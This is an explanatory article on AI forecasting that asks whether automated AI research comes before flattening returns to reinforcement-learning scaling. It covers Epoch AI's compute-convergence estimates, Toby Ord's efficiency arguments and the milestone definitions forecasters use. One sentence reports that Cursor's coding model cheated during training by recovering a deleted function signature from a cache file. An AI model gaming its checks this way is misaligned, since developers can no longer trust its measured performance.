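# Which comes first in AI forecasts: automated AI research or flattening returns to reinforcement learning

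## What "automation" and "flattening" mean in these forecasts

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach specified levels of ability, mostly by extending measured trends and modeling what drives them. Since 2024, much of the measured progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score for each attempt. Forecasters disagree about how long RL can keep producing gains at this rate, and about when AI systems will take over AI research, which could lead to gains from other sources. Many forecasts for the next few years depend on whether returns to RL flatten before or after AI research is automated, but "flattening" and "automation" each have several meanings, so two people who use the same words may be making different predictions.

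### How a model learns, and what its answers cost

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large and varied body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, its developers give it problems and reward correct answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, described this method in an essay written when the "reasoning models" trained this way were new. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek documented unusually openly. R1's reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, not on the steps leading to it. The model still learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and longer chains gave better answers.

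RL of this kind needs a fast, inexpensive way to score attempts. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can judge a proof automatically, and unit tests can do the same for code, so a model can make many attempts and learn from each. A robot arm loading a dishwasher can make far fewer, since each attempt may take several minutes. Video editing happens entirely on a computer, but judging an edit is slow and expensive. Epoch AI argued that most economically valuable work is more like video editing than like writing proofs, and that a significant fraction of AI research is too, because it depends on results from the world. How much RL helps with such work therefore depends largely on transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those in a model's training. For example, a model shows transfer if practicing on coding puzzles makes it better at planning a research project.

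A model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation, so longer reasoning costs more. A developer pays for training once but pays for this computation, called inference compute, every time the model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* separates two ways that RL improves performance. In the case he examined, RL raised performance somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning. It also let the model make productive use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which contributed a much larger boost. If an answer cost one cent before, an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 cents each time.

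### Why the compute axis is logarithmic

Charts of AI progress usually plot capability against the logarithm of compute, so that each step along the axis is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten. This scale is convenient because training runs differ in size by many factors of ten, and the points plotted on it tend to fall near a straight line. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites curves that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3, on which scores in a difficult mathematics competition rise by roughly equal amounts for each tenfold increase in what is probably RL compute. Rigorous studies of this relationship were lacking when Epoch AI wrote, and the evidence came from mathematics and coding.

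Even a straight line on such a chart means each extra unit of compute adds less than the last. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, and the next equal gain, from 10 to 100, takes 90 more. Returns therefore diminish, in the everyday sense, from the start, and the dispute is over whether the line itself bends.

Better software gets more performance from the same compute. If a new training method reaches the old score with a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute achieves what ten did before. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took the same amount of training compute. Many forecasts depend on the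 overall rate of software progress, for which the article's best guess is about 10x a year, with a very wide 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

### Three things that "flattening" can mean

A compute slowdown is the point at which RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, almost certainly meaning RL compute, and released o3 four months after o1. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000x a year, while total training compute grows about 4x a year. RL compute could grow faster than the total because it started as a small share of it. An RL stage that uses 1% of a fixed training budget can grow tenfold twice before it uses the whole budget. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

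Returns to reinforcement learning (RL) flatten when each tenfold increase in RL compute adds less capability than the one before. This might happen if developers ran short of suitable problems to train on.

Then there is the progress slowdown, in which measured capability returns to a slower yearly trend, whatever the cause.

Progress can slow because compute grows more slowly, even if returns don't fall. Suppose every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points on some test. If compute grows 1,000x a year, that is three tenfold increases, which add 30 points. If it grows 4x a year, that is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase (the base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.602), which adds about 6 points. Yearly progress is four-fifths lower, though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. Falling returns can also slow progress while compute grows quickly, as in the last row below.

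| Invented case | Growth of RL compute in the year | Points per tenfold | Points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scaling | 1,000x | 10 | 30 |
| Compute slowdown | 4x | 10 | 6 |
| Falling returns | 1,000x | 10, then 5, then 2.5 | 17.5 |

Yearly scores alone are not enough to tell whether gains shrank because of a compute slowdown or because returns fell. The difference matters because a company that finds a much larger budget can buy the old gains again after a compute slowdown, but gets less for the same spending once returns have fallen.

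A compute slowdown does not have to end fast progress either. Epoch AI allows that most of the gains in reasoning models may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case they could continue. If each tenfold increase in effective compute now adds 10 points on the invented test, and software improves 10x a year throughout, the yearly gain is 40 points before the compute slowdown (four tenfold increases) and 16 after it. If automated research raised software progress from 10x to 100x a year, the gain after the slowdown would be 26 points. Automation could make up for flattening in this way, assuming that software gains do not themselves depend on growing compute. Epoch AI reports some evidence that they do. Certain innovations, such as the move to the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs.

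### From faster engineers to automated researchers

The lowest degree of automation is AI that speeds up human engineers. Forecasters measure it as uplift, the factor by which AI accelerates a specified kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives a simple formula for uplift in its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If AI handles a fraction *f* of the tasks in negligible time and people must still do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. METR assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives an uplift between 1.33x and 2x.

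Estimates based on engineers' actual work are less precise. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

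Speeding up coding does not speed up research by the same amount, because research also requires experiment compute, the computation a laboratory spends on testing ideas before any final training run. A laboratory preparing an RL run, for instance, may have to try many sets of problems and many ways of scoring them in parallel. In *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave the example of a 50% rise in researchers' productivity, which might make algorithmic progress only about 15% faster because compute is limited. Jurkovic also assumed that algorithms accounted for half of all AI progress in 2024, in which case overall progress would be about 7 or 8% faster.

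A formula in METR's note gives nearly the same figure. In it, research output equals labor raised to one power times compute raised to another. METR puts labor's share of the two exponents between 0.12 and 0.35. If the exponents add up to one, then 1.5 times the labor, with compute unchanged, gives about 1.15 times the output at the top of that range (1.5^0.35) and 1.05 times at the bottom.

The next degree is the Automated Coder (AC), a milestone defined by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AI company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a stricter test: a present-day AI company with no human coders, and with the AI running on 5% of the company's compute, must progress as fast as it would with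 human coders and no AI. People may still decide which experiments the code is for.

Older forecasts from the same group predicted when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive, a milestone that requires much faster coding with less compute. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes its best engineer a month. Both definitions limit the compute budget, so meeting them depends partly on how much inference compute the agents use. A system that could do all the coding, but only by reasoning for so long that it used half the company's computers, would be neither an AC nor an SC.

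Coding does not include research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. If there are twenty plausible changes to a training method but only enough compute to test three, a researcher with good taste picks three that the laboratory will learn something from. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) qualifies as an AC, matches the taste of the company's top human researcher, and does this part of the work with 1% of the compute, which makes the human researchers obsolete.

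Forecasters need a measurable quantity to date these milestones, and the AI Futures Project has mainly used METR's time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at 80% of tasks of that length. The original AI Futures Model used assumptions about time horizon to set the effective compute that an AC requires (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

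The measured time horizon depends heavily on the tasks. According to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the 50% horizon on certain easily checked software engineering (SWE) tasks seems to be around 20 times longer than on METR's own set. This is evidence that models do much better where checking is easy than they do elsewhere, a gap that transfer would have to close.

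The blog Planned Obsolescence warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, choosing a different milestone can easily double or triple the median forecast. It counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. METR's note instead measures the share of research tasks automated, and sets its milestone at 99% because in its model that share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project thinks that is unrealistic for coding, and its model lets the automated share of coding tasks reach 100%.

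### The question about order

The question is which milestone (faster engineers, an AC or a SAR) comes before which kind of flattening (a compute slowdown, falling returns or a progress slowdown). One forecast can give different answers for different pairs, and it can put flattening first while still expecting automation soon. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote at the end of 2025 that growth in time horizons would probably revert toward its long-run average as RL became the majority of training compute. That is a progress slowdown caused by a compute slowdown. He expected it before an AC, but he still expected the slower trend to reach one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 and gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

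Many forecasts only imply which comes first. METR's note has quantities only for total compute and software efficiency, with none for RL, so readers have to infer its assumptions about RL from the growth rates it uses for those two. *How far can reasoning models scale* covers the compute slowdown but gives no date for automated research.

Three assumptions largely determine whether a forecast puts automated AI research or flattening returns to RL first. The first is the returns to RL, meaning how much capability the next tenfold increase in RL compute adds and whether that amount shrinks. The second is transfer, or how far practice on checkable tasks improves the parts of research that no program can score, especially taste. The third is the value of research labor, meaning how much faster AI improves when skilled work becomes abundant but experiment compute stays scarce.

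## Epoch AI's estimate of when reinforcement learning compute stops growing fast

The slowdown in RL compute growth is the easiest kind of flattening to put a date on, because its timing depends only on how far RL compute is below the total compute of the largest training runs and how fast it is catching up. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated both in May 2025. He concluded that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with that total in perhaps a year and then grow only as fast as the total, about 4x a year.

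### The clues to how much compute RL was using

Epoch AI measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs in spring 2025 took more than 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). OpenAI had not said how much of its compute for o1 or o3 went to RL, so Epoch AI had to combine a ratio for OpenAI's models with absolute figures for other companies' models.

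The tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 comes from a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, in OpenAI's livestream for o3. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Josh You took it to mean RL compute because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25%, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining. The inference seems sound, but it covers only one increase at one company. Converting that increase to a yearly rate also assumes that the two training runs were four months apart, as the releases were.

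For an absolute figure, Josh You relied mainly on DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. Ege Erdil had calculated its RL compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. He estimated from DeepSeek's charts that training took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. He assumed that each step used 1,024 problems with 64 attempts at each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, which makes about 2 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token, and Erdil allowed 8 operations per parameter. This gives about 6e23 FLOP, a fifth of what pretraining took. His biggest source of uncertainty was the number of problems and attempts per step, since half as many problems would mean half the compute.

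Later disclosures suggest that the estimate was several times too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version of the model this RL stage produced, took 100,000 hours of chip time. It puts that at 3.75% of pretraining, apparently also measured in chip time. To fit the estimated 6e23 FLOP into those hours, each chip would have needed to perform about 1.7e15 operations a second, more than the 1.5e15 that Erdil took as its peak. If the chips ran at 23% of peak, as he inferred for DeepSeek's pretraining, the RL stage took about 1.2e23 FLOP. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also disclosed a training cost of $294,000 for R1, compared with Erdil's estimate of about $1 million.

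Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1, used 140,000 hours of chip time for RL. Assuming that the chips ran at 30% of peak, Josh You converted this to about 1e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 1e20 FLOP for RL. But both models had first learned from solutions written by other reasoning models, R1 in Nvidia's case and o3-mini in Microsoft's, so their RL compute is a poor guide to how much a laboratory needs to be the first to reach that level of performance. R1 also had a head start. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1's base model had seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

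You's last clue was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. The small sums may have been illustrative, and Amodei could presumably only guess what other companies spent. You's loose conclusion from all the clues was that RL for o1, and most likely for o3, used less compute than the largest whole training runs, but probably not many orders of magnitude less.

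### From a gap to a date

The time until RL compute reaches total training compute at the frontier is the gap between them divided by the difference in their growth rates, both in orders of magnitude. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it gains 3 orders of magnitude a year while the total gains 0.6. The gap then shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gap closes in 1/2.4 of a year, or five months. The other growth rates considered are tenfold every three months and tenfold every five months.

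| Gap at the start | 10x every 3 months | 10x every 4 months | 10x every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 3.5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Two orders of magnitude | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| Three orders of magnitude | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

With Erdil's figure for R1, the gap to 1e26 is about 2.2 orders of magnitude. At the middle growth rate, that gap would close 11 months after R1's release in January 2025, which agrees with You's remark that convergence would probably come by 2026. With the lower figure of 1.2e23, the gap is 2.9 orders of magnitude and the date moves to about April 2026. A fivefold error in the main piece of evidence shifts the forecast by less than four months.

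An error in the growth rate would affect the estimate far more. If RL compute had grown 10x a year instead of 1,000x, a 100x gap would have taken five years to close. The single step from o1 to o3 was You's main evidence for the faster rate.

After convergence, a laboratory that used to increase its RL compute tenfold in four months needs about 20 months to do it. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in capability, the yearly gain from RL compute falls fivefold. Toby Ord has tried to estimate how large the gain from each tenfold increase is, which determines how much capability is lost to the slowdown. Epoch AI has since put the growth of total training compute at about 5x a year, which would make the drop a little over fourfold. That growth may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, continued scaling would require a faster buildout of computing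 overall. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, that would take dramatic economic changes.

### Why RL could stall earlier, or keep improving later

RL could stall before the compute runs out, because a laboratory needs problems hard enough to teach the model something, and You doubted that it could find or write enough of them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into this problem while training its own coding model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during the RL run, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it, with the existing tests used to check the result. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering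 a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. A developer can evidently create more problems when it runs short, at least in coding, but it then has to watch for shortcuts.

You was also unsure how well RL would generalize beyond mathematics and coding. If it generalizes poorly, labs have less reason to spend a large share of their training budgets on it. His colleague Matthew Barnett, who had argued in an essay for Epoch AI that most valuable work is expensive to check, added a second condition for RL to work well, which is that the pretraining data must already contain a lot about the task. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives a small counterexample in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which runs on a version of o3 and compiles reports from the web.

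Experiments could also keep RL below the frontier, because they compete with the final run for the same chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12% and 23%, with wide error bars. If RL needs unusually many experiments, it will not scale as far as You's calculation allows. But a laboratory that uses 90% of its research compute outside final runs could move some of it into one very large RL run and outpace the 4x trend for a while, though it would then test fewer ideas.

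You's remaining reservation was that better data and algorithms could keep progress fast after compute growth slows. Khatri and colleagues found one such gain in their RL experiments, which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They raised the limit of the model's pass rate from 52% to 61% by doing one part of its calculation at higher numerical precision.

The same experiments complicate the assumption of constant gains per tenfold. The pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve as compute *C* grew:

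*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* equal to 1, the first tenfold increase in compute past the midpoint adds 41% of the total gain, and the next adds only 8%. Over the middle stretch, though, the curve is close to the straight line on OpenAI's charts. Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to one model trained on a fixed set of problems, and found that a larger model had a higher ceiling. Their result is good evidence that a single run levels off, but weaker evidence about a laboratory that keeps moving to larger models and harder problems.

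### What developers disclosed afterwards

xAI released Grok 4 two months after You's analysis. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times the compute of earlier runs. If that is literally true, one laboratory had converged by July 2025, and its previous RL runs had been only about one order of magnitude below pretraining. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in training efficiency. If this came on top of the extra compute, effective compute for RL rose about 60x in one generation, and algorithms supplied over two-fifths of the increase in orders of magnitude.

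xAI gave no figure in FLOP, however. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the slide on which xAI presented the tenfold increase had no labels on its vertical axis, and warned readers not to treat it as precise. "Pretraining scale" may also refer to chip time. RL consists largely of generating text, which uses chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak for RL against 15% to 35% for pretraining. Equal chip time would then give RL roughly half as many operations, or fewer. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of Grok 4's training, about 5e26 FLOP, does not settle the matter, because it depends largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

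OpenAI appears to have raised RL's share of training compute partly by cutting pretraining. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because OpenAI focused on post-training, which includes RL, and applied it to a smaller model. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods allowed developers to cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance, so a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

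A cut like this brings convergence closer for that one model, but it also leaves the laboratory room to scale back up to the largest runs. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about 5x a year. A laboratory that returns to larger runs can therefore keep increasing RL compute quickly for some time after RL has taken up most of the compute in a smaller run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be such a return. Even so, it thought in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing at the same pace for much more than a year.

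Cursor, a smaller developer, gives the most explicit disclosure. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), it reports that it scaled RL 20x on an unchanged pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Scores on its internal coding benchmark kept rising. Another 20x increase in RL compute would multiply the model's total training compute more than tenfold, so RL can no longer grow much unless the whole budget grows too. By May 2026, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times the total compute. However, Composer's base model may be well below the frontier, in which case RL could use more compute than its pretraining and still be far short of 1e26 FLOP.

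| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 1e20 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Model first learned from o3-mini's solutions |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 1e23 FLOP | Under 1% | Model first learned from R1's solutions |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Erdil's estimate | About 6e23 FLOP | About 20% | Guessed number of attempts per step |
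| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from chip time | About 1.2e23 FLOP | 3.75% of chip time | Assumes chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining |
| Grok 4 | No figure | "Pretraining scale" | May mean chip time |
| Composer 1.5 | No figure | Over 100%, counting all post-training | Unknown size of base model |

RL compute seems to have reached the scale of pretraining compute at two developers between July 2025 and February 2026, roughly when You expected. The evidence is indirect for OpenAI, the company whose growth rate he extrapolated.

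### The Epoch Capabilities Index after the expected slowdown

If convergence came on schedule and RL compute was the main source of progress, gains in measured capability should have begun to slow by 2026. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show no slowdown. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can track progress after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Its earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024.

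Growth in RL compute may still have slowed, because the index reflects gains from any source. If growth in RL compute supplied 9 of the 15 points per year before convergence and other sources supplied 6, RL compute would add about 2 points per year afterward. The other sources would then have to more than double their contribution, to about 13, to keep the index on its course. They may have done so. Larger pretraining runs, better algorithms, longer reasoning when a model is in use and AI tools that speed up a laboratory's engineers can all raise the score. If RL compute instead supplied only 3 of the 15 points, its slowdown would lower the yearly rate by 2.4 points, which would be hard to notice when estimates of that rate already range from 14 to 16.

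The slowdown may also be too recent to see. With a gap of three orders of magnitude in January 2025 and tenfold growth every five months, convergence would not have come until September 2026, and developers release models months after they start training them. The steady index is consistent with a compute slowdown in late 2025 that other gains offset, or with RL compute that was still growing tenfold every few months the following summer. It is hard to explain only if the leading laboratories converged early, RL compute was the main driver of progress, and nothing replaced it.

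## Toby Ord's estimate of what more reinforcement learning compute buys

In two essays from September and October 2025, the second revised as a paper in November, Toby Ord estimated how much adding RL compute improves a model's capability. He concluded that a given gain takes far more extra compute through RL than through pretraining or longer reasoning. He thought RL was an efficient way to improve models only while it used a small share of training compute, and that this period was nearly over.

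### What a model can learn from one attempt

Ord's September 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Identifying one of GPT-4's roughly 100,000 possible tokens takes about 16 bits (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds). Once the model has learned which tokens are common, the figure drops to about 11. Late in pretraining, the model can largely predict the next token from context, and Ord estimates that the token then provides about 3 bits of new information.

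In RL on tasks with a pass-or-fail check, the model learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the result carries this many bits:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so each attempt gives very little information when a model is being trained to do more reliably what it can already do. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. With more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than late pretraining. The gap is wider for longer tasks. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens for each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guessed that an attempt at such a task takes about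 a million tokens of output, in which case the difference would be more than a millionfold.

Ord gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. They are upper limits on how much a model could learn in either kind of training, and it may learn less. A grader can award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Knowing whether a plan worked is also usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

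Ord's best guess is that RL succeeded anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth, though it adds little breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made an agent worse at learning another. If the same holds for language models, RL on coding will improve coding much more than research taste.

The information gap does not explain Ord's next claim, that RL improves less than pretraining with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose that performance rises by the same number of points whenever information grows tenfold. If RL yields a millionth as much information per unit of compute, it needs a million times as much compute to match pretraining, but each tenfold increase still adds the same number of points. RL would gain less per tenfold increase only if its disadvantage grew with compute, which could happen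 as laboratories train on longer tasks. For RL to need three tenfold increases where pretraining needs one, attempts would have to become 100 times as long with every 1,000x increase in RL compute. Ord expects attempts to lengthen but gives no rate, and he says only that the information gap "fits" the poor scaling he found elsewhere.

### The exchange rate in OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each covering a range of about 100x. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated from these charts that 100x more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100x more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord rounded the ratio to two, which means RL needs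 twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. At that ratio, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000x more RL compute. Without the rounding, it takes about 4,300x.

Josh You used a chart from o3's launch that covers four orders of magnitude of RL compute and another version of AIME. On that chart, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much RL compute.

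Ord also compared how many tokens older models need to match newer ones. o1 needed about three times as many as o3, which agrees with his exchange rate because o3 had ten times o1's RL compute. o3 in turn needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support because OpenAI had not disclosed that model's RL compute, so Ord could say only that another tenfold increase would fit.

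Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. The o1 charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and outsiders do not know which other details affected the slopes. Ord had already addressed the missing numbers in his November paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by reproducing a version of the charts on which OpenAI had marked relative compute. That version confirms the 100x range. The other objections stand, and the slopes come from one company's early reasoning models on one mathematics competition.

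Epoch AI's more damaging objection is that RL has probably become more efficient since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny share of training costs, and developers have since found better training methods and more varied tasks. As an example, Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they show that the slope can vary but not how much it has changed in frontier models.

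If the slope did double, the 10,000x increase in compute would shrink to 100x, because a line twice as steep needs half as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. A method that reached every score with a tenth of the compute would help far less, because it would save one order of magnitude once, and each later gain would still require multiplying compute by the same factor.

### From a mathematics test to a GPT-sized step

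Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100x more pretraining compute than the one before. To estimate how much more RL compute would give the same improvement, Ord used a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI. By his reading, both found that it takes roughly 1,000x more inference compute, or three orders of magnitude, to match 100x more training compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so matching a step between GPT models takes six, or 1,000,000x more RL compute.

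Ord called this an educated guess. It depends on all of the following:

| Estimate or assumption | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT-sized step takes 100x more pretraining compute | GPT-1 to GPT-4 | Better data and algorithms contributed to those steps too |
| 1,000x more inference matches 100x more training | Jones's board games and Epoch AI's 2023 analysis | Both came before reasoning models |
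| RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference | OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 | One company and mostly one test |
| The slopes hold for six orders of magnitude | Straight lines over two to four | Ord presumes the lines are the middle of an S-curve |
| Rates from different systems and tasks can be multiplied together | None given | AIME may be a poor guide to general ability |
| RL methods stay as efficient as they were | None given | Epoch AI thinks they have improved |

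Small changes in the exchange rate change the result a lot. With the unrounded ratio from the o1 charts, a GPT-sized step takes about 285,000 times as much RL compute. If the RL slope has doubled since o1, it takes 1,000 times as much.

In Ord's example, growing RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% raises total training compute by less than a tenth. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5x, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about 1,000,000x by late 2025, which by his exchange rate gave developers a GPT-sized improvement, while total training costs had at most doubled. To repeat that improvement with RL on the hardware of the time, xAI would have had to replace each of the 200,000 chips that trained Grok 4 with five datacenters the size of the original,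 and use five years of the world's electricity to run them.

The same increase looks less absurd when spread over time, though still slow. The table below compares the growth rate Epoch AI inferred for early reasoning models with the 4x a year that RL compute can sustain once it catches up with total training compute.

| More RL compute | Worth, by Ord's rates | Time at 1,000x a year | Time at 4x a year |
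|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | About 3x more inference | 4 months | 1.7 years |
| 100x | 10x more inference | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 10,000x | 100x more inference | 16 months | 6.6 years |
| 1,000,000x | A GPT-sized step | 2 years | 10 years |

If Ord's rates are right and automated AI research is a GPT-sized step away, we should therefore not expect RL compute alone to produce it before the mid-2030s. If the slope were twice as steep, the step would take five years instead of ten.

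In October, Ord expected one more tenfold increase in RL compute before scaling stopped being cheap. In the November paper, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

Ord's rates also imply that a laboratory using equal amounts of compute for pretraining and RL should increase pretraining next. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in RL compute, and if pretraining compute grew 4x a year, it would produce an improvement the size of a GPT generation in 3.3 years. Ord did not expect these gains because he believed that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4.5 had used ten times more pretraining compute than its predecessor, and OpenAI soon retired it.

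### Gains from longer reasoning

With RL and pretraining both near their limits, Ord thought inference would be the only form of compute left to scale. He had argued earlier that most of the gain from reasoning models came from inference anyway. To support this, he used Epoch AI's data to compare Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which is probably derived from Sonnet 3.6. On an AIME benchmark, Sonnet 3.7's score rises by 30 points with each tenfold increase in the length of its reasoning. Sonnet 3.6, which gives short answers, scores only slightly below this trend. The gain at a fixed length is therefore small, while making answers about 30 times as long adds around 44 points.

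The split helps show how much of the gain users have to pay for each time they use the model. It is less clear as an account of what caused the gain, because Sonnet 3.6 could not have added those 44 points by writing more. Longer answers helped only after RL had taught the model to use them, so the larger part of the gain required both RL and longer answers.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Model, one of its authors replied to a reader who had cited Ord. The author thought that a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from inference scaling, and compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, which are 10,000x apart in effective compute in the model. On METR's tasks, the closely related GPT-4o levels off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. No amount of extra inference compute would get the older model to two hours, so Ord's exchange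 rate can't be applied there. If most of the gains had come from inference, the author would have assumed that time horizons are currently growing more slowly, which would push back the forecast date for an Automated Coder.

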